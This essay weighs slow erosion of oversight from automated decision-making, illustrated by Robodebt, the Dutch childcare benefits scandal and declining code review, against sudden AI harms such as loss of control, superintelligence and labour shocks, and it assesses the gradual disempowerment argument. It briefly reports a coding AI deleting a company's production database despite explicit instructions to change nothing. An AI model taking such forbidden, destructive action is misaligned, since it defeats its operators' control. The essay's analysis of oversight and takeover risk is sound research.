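# Comparing the slow erosion of institutional accountability with sudden AI catastrophes

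## What is being compared and who compares it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm slowly or suddenly. One slow harm is that oversight weakens as public offices and firms hand routine decisions to software. Sudden harms include a loss of control over very capable AI systems and a collapse in employment too fast for workers or governments to adjust. Governments, funders, AI companies and researchers have limited money and staff for reducing these harms, so they have to decide how much effort each one deserves.

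Suppose a welfare ministry has money for twenty new posts, and software already drafts most of its decisions on who receives a benefit and who must pay money back. The ministry could hire case reviewers, who would read a share of the files, ask how the software reached its decisions and overturn the bad ones. Or it could hire emergency planners, who would work out which systems to disconnect if an AI system in the payment network ran out of control, who may give the order, and how to pay claimants by hand in the meantime. The reviewers would probably find errors within weeks. The country might never need the planners. If it did, twenty might be far too few, or they might be enough to keep the disruption to a week instead of a year.

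### Institutional accountability

Institutional accountability is an arrangement in which a decision-maker must explain its decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences. The usual source is Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions that scholars of government now apply much more widely. It calls the decision-maker the actor and the body the forum, and describes their relationship in three stages. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct and, where something went wrong, justify it. The forum can then ask questions. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

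In the welfare ministry, the actor is the benefits office. Its forum might be a court, an audit office, a parliamentary committee, a professional body or an association of claimants. Bovens counts all of these as possible forums, though he doubts that public panels and client groups always qualify, since many of them cannot judge or punish. Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of punishment. Bovens thinks it should, because without it the actor is only providing information. But he prefers the milder word "consequences", which allows him to include ombudsmen who cannot impose fines but still get people their money back. A forum's power to block or amend a decision also counts, and it is the most important power for someone with a wrongful debt.

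Accountability is different from transparency, accuracy and public trust. A ministry can publish all the code for its benefit software without making it anyone's job to read it. Accuracy measures how often an office decides correctly, but not what happens to people when it makes a mistake. An office that is right 99 times in 100 may give the hundredth claimant no way to challenge its decision, while a strict tribunal may oversee an office that makes many errors. Better software could therefore raise accuracy in the same year that the ministry dismisses its reviewers. People may also trust an office that nobody checks, and a good inquiry may lower their trust by exposing what the office did.

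"Accountability" is also used more loosely, as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard of good conduct for officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an institutional arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account. Officials may have the virtue even where the mechanism has stopped working.

Erosion of accountability is a gradual loss of the practical ability to question, correct or punish decisions, even where the formal rules stay in place. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who includes in accountability "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". These capabilities cost money and require staff with enough time and expertise to see what is wrong with a file. A tribunal can keep its full legal powers after its staff have lost that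 time and expertise.

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or to prepare those decisions for a human to approve. It can gradually weaken these capabilities in several ways, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages this bias.

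### Loss of control, superintelligence and labour shock

A sudden catastrophe is severe harm that arrives faster than institutions can detect it and respond. Accountability in Bovens's sense works after the fact, though he allows that it can also prevent some harm, because officials who expect a bad verdict will change course beforehand. A tribunal can order the repayment of a wrongful debt, but it can't respond to a disaster that has destroyed it.

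Loss of control, the most discussed candidate, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. Many accounts of it involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every cognitive task. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave an early definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which explicitly included general wisdom and social skills.

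Published definitions of loss of control differ considerably in how severe the outcome must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared the two that came out of the broadest consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They point out that this has arguably happened already, for instance when a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The database case falls well short of the definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which required systems to be outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this wording left open whether a very costly recovery would count. The main chapter on loss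 of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* settles the question by including cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

The same authors reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They sort such events into three degrees:

- deviation, which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
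- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Their graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. The choice of axes is sensible, but they acknowledge using the same damage estimate for both, so the graph cannot show a scenario that is severe and brief, or mild and lasting. The erosion of accountability may well be mild and lasting. They also left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain.

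The 2026 safety report makes a similar distinction. Its chapter covers *active* loss of control, and a footnote excludes the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control weakens without any system resisting them. The report therefore also classes the slow harm as loss of control, which anyone who reads only the main definition will miss.

A labour shock is a fall in employment or wages too fast for workers and public support to adjust. The report cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could perform or complement tasks in those jobs. High exposure is not in itself a labour shock, and economists disagree about how many of these jobs would disappear.

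### Decisive and accumulative risk

The best-known attempt to put slow and sudden harms in one scheme is *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024). Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline in humanity's prospects from which it cannot recover. In the conventional picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, one abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, ends or cripples civilisation. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

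The two cases differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence pursuing some goal acquires computing power, uses it to acquire more, and gains access to every system it needs without resistance. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of the economy or politics, the disruptions worsen one another, and every round leaves less capacity to repair the damage.

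Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The story shows how moderate harms could combine into a fatal one, but not how likely that is. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That is reasonable, but it is not an estimate of probability, and she lists quantifying accumulative risk among the problems still to solve.

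Both hypotheses end in existential catastrophe, so a benefits office that ruins ten thousand households falls under neither unless it also contributes to a wider collapse. The accumulative path ends abruptly despite its slow build-up.

### Four properties behind "gradual" and "sudden"

That abrupt ending is a sign that the words "gradual" and "sudden" combine several separate properties: how long the cause takes to form, how quickly the harm spreads once it starts, whether someone in a position to act sees it in time, and whether ordinary means, such as refunds, elections or new laws, can restore what people have lost. Three invented cases show that these properties can vary independently.

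| Case | Speed of the cause | Speed of the harm | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongful debt scheme that runs for years | Fast: one decision to adopt a faulty rule | Fast for each household, slow in total | Plain to each debtor, hard to see as a pattern | The state can refund money, but not lost homes or health |
| A three-year collapse in office jobs | Mixed: years of technical progress, then quick adoption | Fast beside retraining and legislation | High, through payroll and unemployment figures | Unclear: employers may never need the staff again |
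| An abrupt failure after a decade of weakened oversight | Slow | Very fast | Low before the failure, total afterwards | Depends on which institutions survive |

Little about the debt scheme is slow except the correction, though it looks like a typical gradual harm. Real benefit scandals have followed the same course. Suppose the faulty rule produces 1,000 wrongful debts a month. If a working appeal body notices the pattern after three months, 3,000 households have suffered; if it takes five years, 60,000 have. The case reviewers in the welfare ministry would be useful because they would shorten that delay.

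A collapse in office jobs over three years would be slow compared with a bank run. But it would still be sudden if a government needed four years to pass a law, fund the courses and retrain the first cohort, because suddenness depends on how fast institutions can respond. Good statistics would show everyone the collapse clearly, but wouldn't help much by themselves. Detection is most useful when a remedy is ready and nobody is looking for the problem, as with the debts.

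The abrupt failure is the hardest to budget for because its harm is sudden, but much of the work that would have prevented it belongs with the slow catastrophes. Writers on loss of control increasingly describe failures of this kind. Stix and colleagues expect that, without careful management, society will reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears. The catalyst might be a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, or a simple malfunction.

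The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. But in a later interview, *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), one of its authors describes it as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already under way. The first is an end state, and the second is a process that might lead to it. An analyst who confuses them will either count a glitch as a catastrophe or classify all of the slow erosion as sudden.

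### Local and permanent losses

How serious the slow harm is depends heavily on whether someone can still repair it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Loss of control also does not require an AI to gain control of anything, since disruption alone can be enough.

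Their point carries over to accountability. A claimant may have no real way to contest a decision while the ministry's auditors still can, and if the auditors fail, a court or parliament may step in. The loss can be very serious for the claimant but remain local, and it can be repaired because a higher forum still works. Bovens describes such a chain, in which ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to press the minister. A failing court system therefore seems more alarming in the long run than ten failing benefit offices under sound courts, even if the offices under the failing courts are sound.

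Humanity would permanently lose influence only if every forum that could repair the others failed. The irreversibility threshold is the point after which people can no longer recover lost influence by ordinary means. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humanity could cross this threshold through many small transfers of tasks and decisions to AI, without any AI seizing power. Good evidence that software weakens oversight in welfare offices does not establish this much larger claim.

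### Who makes the comparison

Government risk offices must decide which events are worth planning for. In its 2011 national risk assessment, the United States Department of Homeland Security set the threshold at $100 million in direct losses for an earthquake or a flood and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Such thresholds suit disasters that happen at a specific time. A debt scheme may cost as much but never meet the threshold, because it consists of many small events.

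Funders and their advisers must decide where the next grant or career should go. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, looks for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. Its profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes the problem as potentially very important, says its likelihood is highly uncertain, and mainly recommends more research. The profile also discloses that 80,000 Hours' largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which it lists as a possible place to work on the issue.

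AI companies must decide which dangers to test for before a release and how much access to give their systems. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without being legally required to, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chin and colleagues name Meta, Google DeepMind, NAVER and xAI among the companies whose policies address loss of control. A weakened appeals process is harder for developers to test for, because the weakening happens in a customer's office months after the sale.

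Researchers must decide what to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for assessing loss-of-control risk and for downstream impacts. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to the failures of a superintelligence. Under separate headings, a sudden failure that developed over ten years could easily go unstudied.

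## How routine automation weakens oversight

An office can stop overseeing its own decisions without anyone intending it. On the usual account, software first produces more decisions than reviewers can read. The reviewers begin to defer to its output, and their approval becomes a formality. Because they no longer do the underlying work, they lose the skill for it and leave thinner records, so appeals become harder to win. Eventually the office regards all this as normal and uses it as the standard for judging further automation. Each step makes the next more likely, though none is inevitable, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

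### Too many decisions for the reviewers

Suppose a welfare ministry's software produces 10,000 decisions a day, and its twenty case reviewers can each spend seven hours a day checking them. They have about 50 seconds for each decision, which is long enough to open the file, see the recommended outcome and click to accept it. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the team can properly review 420 decisions a day, or 4.2% of the total. Reviewing all of them properly would take about 476 people.

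The ministry could instead tell its reviewers to read a random 420 files carefully and leave the rest. If the software gets 1% of cases wrong, it produces 100 wrong decisions a day, and the team would find about four. The other 96 claimants would get no help that day. But the sample would have about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁴²⁰) of containing at least one error, so the team would soon learn that something was wrong, provided it could recognise errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which watches the overall pattern and changes the system. A team that skims every file in 50 seconds may well do neither.

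More automation makes the shortage worse because another decision takes almost no work to produce but as much work as before to review. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes the term "accountability elasticity" for how much an institution's capacity to explain, contest and correct decisions grows as its output grows. If the ministry doubles its output and keeps the same twenty reviewers, its elasticity is zero and the reviewers have 25 seconds for each file. The essay offers no estimates for real institutions.

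The most extreme reported case comes from American health insurance. In 2023 the news outlet ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, called PXDX, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. According to Stanford Law School, patients received a vaguely worded letter and had to go through further review before they could dispute the decision. Cigna rejected ProPublica's account and said that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. The figures come from ProPublica's sources, not an official inquiry, so they deserve less weight than the findings on the two benefit scandals described later.

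### Why reviewers defer

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists then at Harvard, asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. Human review therefore failed to provide the correction that is supposed to justify it.

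*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 lay participants made decisions about either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score changed how heavily people weighed risk against other aims. This shift widened the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9% and reduced the loan aid granted by 8.3%. The effects were modest, and the participants were only playing judges and loan officers. But a ministry that checked only whether its staff's predictions had improved would miss these effects.

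Studies of real officials give a more mixed picture. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more in any of the experiments. The group of 904 followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal may have made them wary.

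This counts against the idea that officials trust machines more than people, but it does not show that they check machines well. Officials may defer to software as much as they defer to a senior colleague, and unlike a colleague's advice, the software's advice reaches every office at once.

A single session also cannot show what happens after months of use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When the advice was later wrong, they missed even obvious errors. His article gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that reliance grew than of how much it grew. He also cites findings that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when following the explanation takes less effort than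 doing the task unaided.

There is also some evidence that accountability is a remedy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If so, the weakening of oversight can reinforce itself, because reviewers who expect nobody to question them will check less, and a later forum will then have less in their work to question.

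### Approval without understanding

The companies that build AI now face the same problem. Programmers traditionally protect a shared program through code review, in which a colleague reads and comments on each change before it goes in. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague who thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. By that definition of "led", a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output, but need not understand it.

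Remarks by individual employees are weak evidence about a whole company, and no leading AI company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand the code they approve. Bodkin and colleagues therefore examined public software projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. About 80% of changes with no detectable AI use still had a formal review by another person, much as before. But the number of comments reviewers wrote per line fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk through automation, people were reviewing fewer than 30% of changes by the end of the period.

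Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since reviewers may have less to say about tidy code or may leave routine remarks to other software. The decline in both groups suggests that AI authorship is not the whole explanation, although undetected AI use would make the groups harder to compare. AI developers run many of these projects, but open-source work differs from the private research of the leading AI companies. Still, a steady review rate with about half the comments per line is roughly what one would expect if approval were becoming a formality.

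Whether reviewers also lose their skills is harder to establish. The best evidence from experienced professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations performed without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patient mix could account for some of the fall.

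*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assistant had not saved a significant amount of time. An office that recruits its reviewers from staff who trained this way may lack expertise from the start, rather than lose it over time.

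Records probably suffer for a related reason. An official who works out a decision usually notes why, while one who accepts a recommendation may leave only a time stamp. Few studies have measured this directly. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility without that power, which creates an illusion of control. In both of the best-known benefit scandals, people received demands for money that nobody had properly explained.

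### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

The technology was a very simple program that spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income while on benefits. The program would assign her A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights and treat her as if she had hidden earnings. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making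 review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of a rigid system of business rules. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that the system was not technically AI.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), traced how the department had removed its own checks (overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The department had previously chosen the files most likely to contain an overpayment and reviewed about 20,000 a year by hand. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and aimed to involve its staff as little as possible. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

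Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the debts were effectively impossible for many people to contest.

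A human reviewer on every Robodebt file may not have been enough. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", in which a reviewer sees only the end of a chain of decisions whose important choices came earlier. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved nearly every debt, because the program usually divided correctly. The mistake was using average income when the law required actual fortnightly income.

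People who could challenge that choice had plenty of warning. Departmental lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first supplied a newer opinion that favoured averaging. When pressed for the 2014 advice, they handed it over with an explanation that the commission found untrue. Some tribunal members ruled against averaging from 2017 onwards, but the tribunal did not publish such first-instance decisions, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The commission later recommended publishing significant first-instance decisions and bringing them to the attention of the department's head. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the commissioner's dismay that the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered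 the scheme at all.

The scheme ended when the government faced litigation. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and in 2020 it cancelled the existing ones and settled a class action. Reuters (2025) put total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, after a further settlement of A$475 million. The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who want an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

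### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved more human judgement and, in one part, more advanced software. Parents in the Netherlands receive an advance towards the cost of childcare, and the tax authority settles the exact amount later. For years it reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or a lack of proof that parents had paid their own share. Families could owe tens of thousands of euros. The authority also wrongly labelled many parents fraudsters and then refused them ordinary repayment plans.

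A parliamentary committee of inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. According to early estimates, about 26,000 parents were affected between roughly 2005 and 2019. Nearly 70,000 later applied for redress, and the authorities have recognised more than 30,000 of them as victims. Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the total cost is several billion euros.

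Software played a narrower part than many accounts suggest. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), by Amnesty International, describes a risk classification model that the tax authority used from 2013. The model learned from past cases, scored applications for benefits and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for a manual check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The official saw the score but no reasons for it, and so had very little basis for judging the application. But the all-or-nothing rule came from a human reading of the law, and investigators opened many of the fraud cases by targeting whole childcare agencies.

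Better software would not have fixed the appeals process, because the Dutch Council of State, the highest administrative court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Journalists, a few members of parliament and a lawyer kept pursuing the matter until the court changed its position. The committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Dutch court had accepted the practice as the law, whereas the Australian forums had failed to stop a practice that some of their own members thought unlawful.

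### How the new practice becomes the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the last step "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed seven crew members. People in an organisation come to accept a departure from their own standards because earlier departures did no visible harm. The shuttle's booster joints had rubber seals that hot gas was not supposed to damage. When seals came back damaged from flights that had landed safely, engineers and managers judged the damage acceptable. Each safe flight made the next judgement easier, and on Vaughan's account this could happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

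In the welfare ministry, the departure would be the 50-second review. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong and the hurried reviewers catch five. The ministry then records an error rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. The missed errors make review look less necessary than it is. A manager who sees only the recorded rate may reasonably ask why the ministry needs twenty people to find five mistakes a day, and may assign ten reviewers, or none, to the next system. The ministry could avoid this by planting known errors among the files and counting how many the reviewers find, which costs very little.

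Australia may offer a current example. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) reports that a program now calculates support packages for older people, and that the human assessor who enters the data cannot override the result. Less than three years earlier, the Robodebt commission had asked for a clear path to review wherever government automates decisions, and the Australian Government had accepted all of its recommendations, at least in principle. The article suggests that officials can regard the lack of an override as normal even after a national scandal, though it does not establish that the packages are wrong. Public criticism of the arrangement is a sign that it is not yet the accepted standard.

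Vaughan's idea of normalised deviance is easy to apply after a disaster, when every earlier compromise looks like a warning. But organisations also relax rules because some checks are unnecessary. Telling these cases from normalised deviance requires independent evidence about errors, which an office that has let its reviews lapse is unlikely to have.

### Human failings, audit trails and late corrections

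People rather than software made the decisive mistakes in both benefit scandals. Australian public servants left income averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet and falsely wrote that the method of calculation would not change. Dutch officials and judges enforced a harsh rule for more than a decade. Before automation, claimants also dealt with officials who were rushed, prejudiced or impossible to reach. Automated systems should therefore be compared with real offices, and in some of those, software would surely treat people more fairly than the staff do.

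Automation in Australia increased the number of people one bad decision could affect and reduced the chance that someone would notice. A careless official harms only the people in one caseload. Under the older system, a compliance officer would often have spoken to someone like the student in the example, heard that she had lost her job in June, and closed the file. Those conversations were a crude form of oversight, and the savings from automation depended on removing them.

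Supporters of automation can fairly argue that software leaves a better record of decisions. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission as saying that automated systems can improve the consistency, accuracy and transparency of decisions. Robodebt partly supports this. Because a single method had produced the debts, the government could find the 381,000 people who had paid and promise them refunds, which would have been far harder if hundreds of officials had each misjudged cases differently. But the method was also simple enough for any payroll clerk to see the flaw, and it stayed in use for four years. A record is useful when someone outside the office can read it and has the power to act. The commission accordingly recommended publishing business rules and algorithms, and creating or expanding a body to audit automated decisions. The advantage may also be smaller for machine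 learning because learned models, as Murray and colleagues note, behave less predictably than rules a person has written.

Courts and inquiries did eventually correct both cases. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement saw it as evidence that Australia's class action system works. But he also observed that the case would probably not have gone ahead if the claimants' law firm had not agreed to work for no fee unless it won and to cover any costs order against them. The correction therefore looks rather fortunate, and it was also late. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it did. The cases of individual officials took longer to resolve. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the commission's sealed chapter on them stayed secret for nearly two and a half years,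 though the investigations it recommended have since finished.

Even so, higher forums could still force refunds and bring down a government, so both losses of accountability were repairable.

### From single institutions to a general trend

There is good evidence that automation can leave a particular institution unable to question its own decisions. Official inquiries documented this in detail in two rich democracies with independent courts. The evidence on whether oversight is declining across institutions in general is much weaker. Inquiries investigate failures, so their reports cannot show how many offices automated their work without losing control of it, or gained better control.

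Robodebt also fits the gradual story less well than its fame suggests. The department deliberately removed the reviewers within about two years to save money; they did not slowly grow inattentive. The other forums' failure to respond lasted longer. In the Netherlands, the harsh rule came before the risk model. Neither case, then, shows attentive reviewers becoming careless because they worked with software.

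The evidence for that part of the mechanism comes from other studies and is incomplete. The risk-score experiments used members of the public, usually for a single session, and the Dutch civil servants deferred no more to an algorithm than to an expert. The colonoscopy study followed professionals through the change, but in only four hospitals and without random assignment. The code review data cover two years and many organisations, but they count comments rather than the errors that reviewers missed. No study described here has followed one public office from its first automated decision, through declining attention and lost skill, to appeals that claimants could no longer win.

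Each step seems plausible, and most have some direct evidence, but the full sequence remains a hypothesis. Confirming a general trend would take repeated measurements of the same offices over several years, including offices that never had a scandal. The ministry with twenty posts to fill already has enough reason to plant test errors in the files, even if the trend turns out not to be general.

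## Whether small losses of oversight add up to a permanent one

In both benefit scandals, somebody outside the failing office could still force a correction. The best-known argument that all such outside checks could fail for good is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. It has five main premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and consent.
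2. AI will make much of that work unnecessary.
3. Competition will punish organisations that keep people in charge anyway.
4. Failures in the economy, the state and culture will make one another worse.
5. At some point the loss will become irreversible.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. To use a made-up figure, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. So someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

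### Work, taxes and votes

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a firm needs employees and customers. People can therefore put pressure on both by striking, resigning, emigrating or shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence, along with votes and laws, helps keep institutions serving people's interests. They draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing a productive population, and which often give their citizens little say. AI could put every government in a similar position, because a state loses much of its incentive to represent its citizens if machines do most of the work.

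The same thing could happen on a small scale in the welfare ministry. Today a minister who wants a cruel rule needs hundreds of officials to apply it, and some of them will object, leak it or delay. If software did their work, the rule would take effect the same afternoon, with no officials to resist it.

Still, people have sources of influence other than their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies pay them pensions and compete for their votes. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. On this view, voters would keep their formal power even if they lost their jobs, and could use it to protect themselves.

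Neither example fully rebuts the argument. Pensioners live in countries that still depend on their children's work, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. No democracy has yet had a population whose labour hardly mattered. Votes are also of limited use unless voters can find out what the state is doing and make it stop. Australians voted in two federal elections while Robodebt was running, and neither ended it. So the first two premises seem right in that people would lose one source of influence, but it is unclear how much influence the remaining sources would give them on their own.

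### Competition and good advice

Suppose two insurers compete. One has a human committee that takes two days to approve a price change, and the other lets an AI system change prices every hour. Customers move to the second insurer, and the first must copy it or shrink, though neither board wanted to give up control. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on states, which must keep up with rivals in wealth and military strength.

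One objection is that if researchers solve the alignment problem, AI systems will reliably do what their users intend and would warn people who were about to lose power. A board could ask its system whether a proposed reorganisation would leave the directors without power, and refuse if so. A minister or a large shareholder could do the same. They would not need to be public-spirited or cooperate with rivals, since people who have power usually want to keep it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly what corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by people, would solve. The commenter concedes that researchers use the word "corrigibility" in different senses.

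Mowshowitz thinks the danger would remain even if every AI system served its user and developer, because people would voluntarily hand over power a little at a time. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* gives a reason why personal AI representatives may not be enough. Suppose people hold 60% of the power to pursue goals, corporations 20% and states 20%. If personal AI then doubles what people can do, while corporations and states, which can afford more computing, triple what they can do, people's share falls to 50% even though everyone has become more capable. The essay concludes that personal representatives would help at the margin without solving the problem.

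A warning also doesn't change the incentives. Both insurers' boards may understand where hourly pricing leads and still adopt it, since the one that abstains loses its customers. But this reply assumes that holding back is very expensive, and in many industries it may not be. A board can let software set prices and keep the right to switch it off. If keeping a human veto made a firm 2% smaller each year relative to an equal-sized rival, it would still be about two-thirds of the rival's size after twenty years. At 20% a year, it would be about 1% of the rival's size. The third premise depends on the size of this penalty, which nobody has measured across the economy. Regulation could also remove the penalty, at least within one country, by requiring every firm to keep a human veto.

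### Economy, state and culture

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises what Kulveit and colleagues expect. In the economy, they expect AI to replace workers and then take over economic decisions. In culture, they expect AI-generated material to transform what people read and watch, and say it may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, they expect an effective AI-run bureaucracy to leave citizens no real way to take part.

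Normally each of these areas can correct the others. Voters can regulate firms, and Dutch journalists helped expose the tax authority. The fourth premise is that AI will weaken all of them in the same period and each failure will make the next more likely. Firms that no longer need workers would have more money for lobbying, a legislature that depends on those firms would not tax them, and media built to hold attention might never draw attention to the problem.

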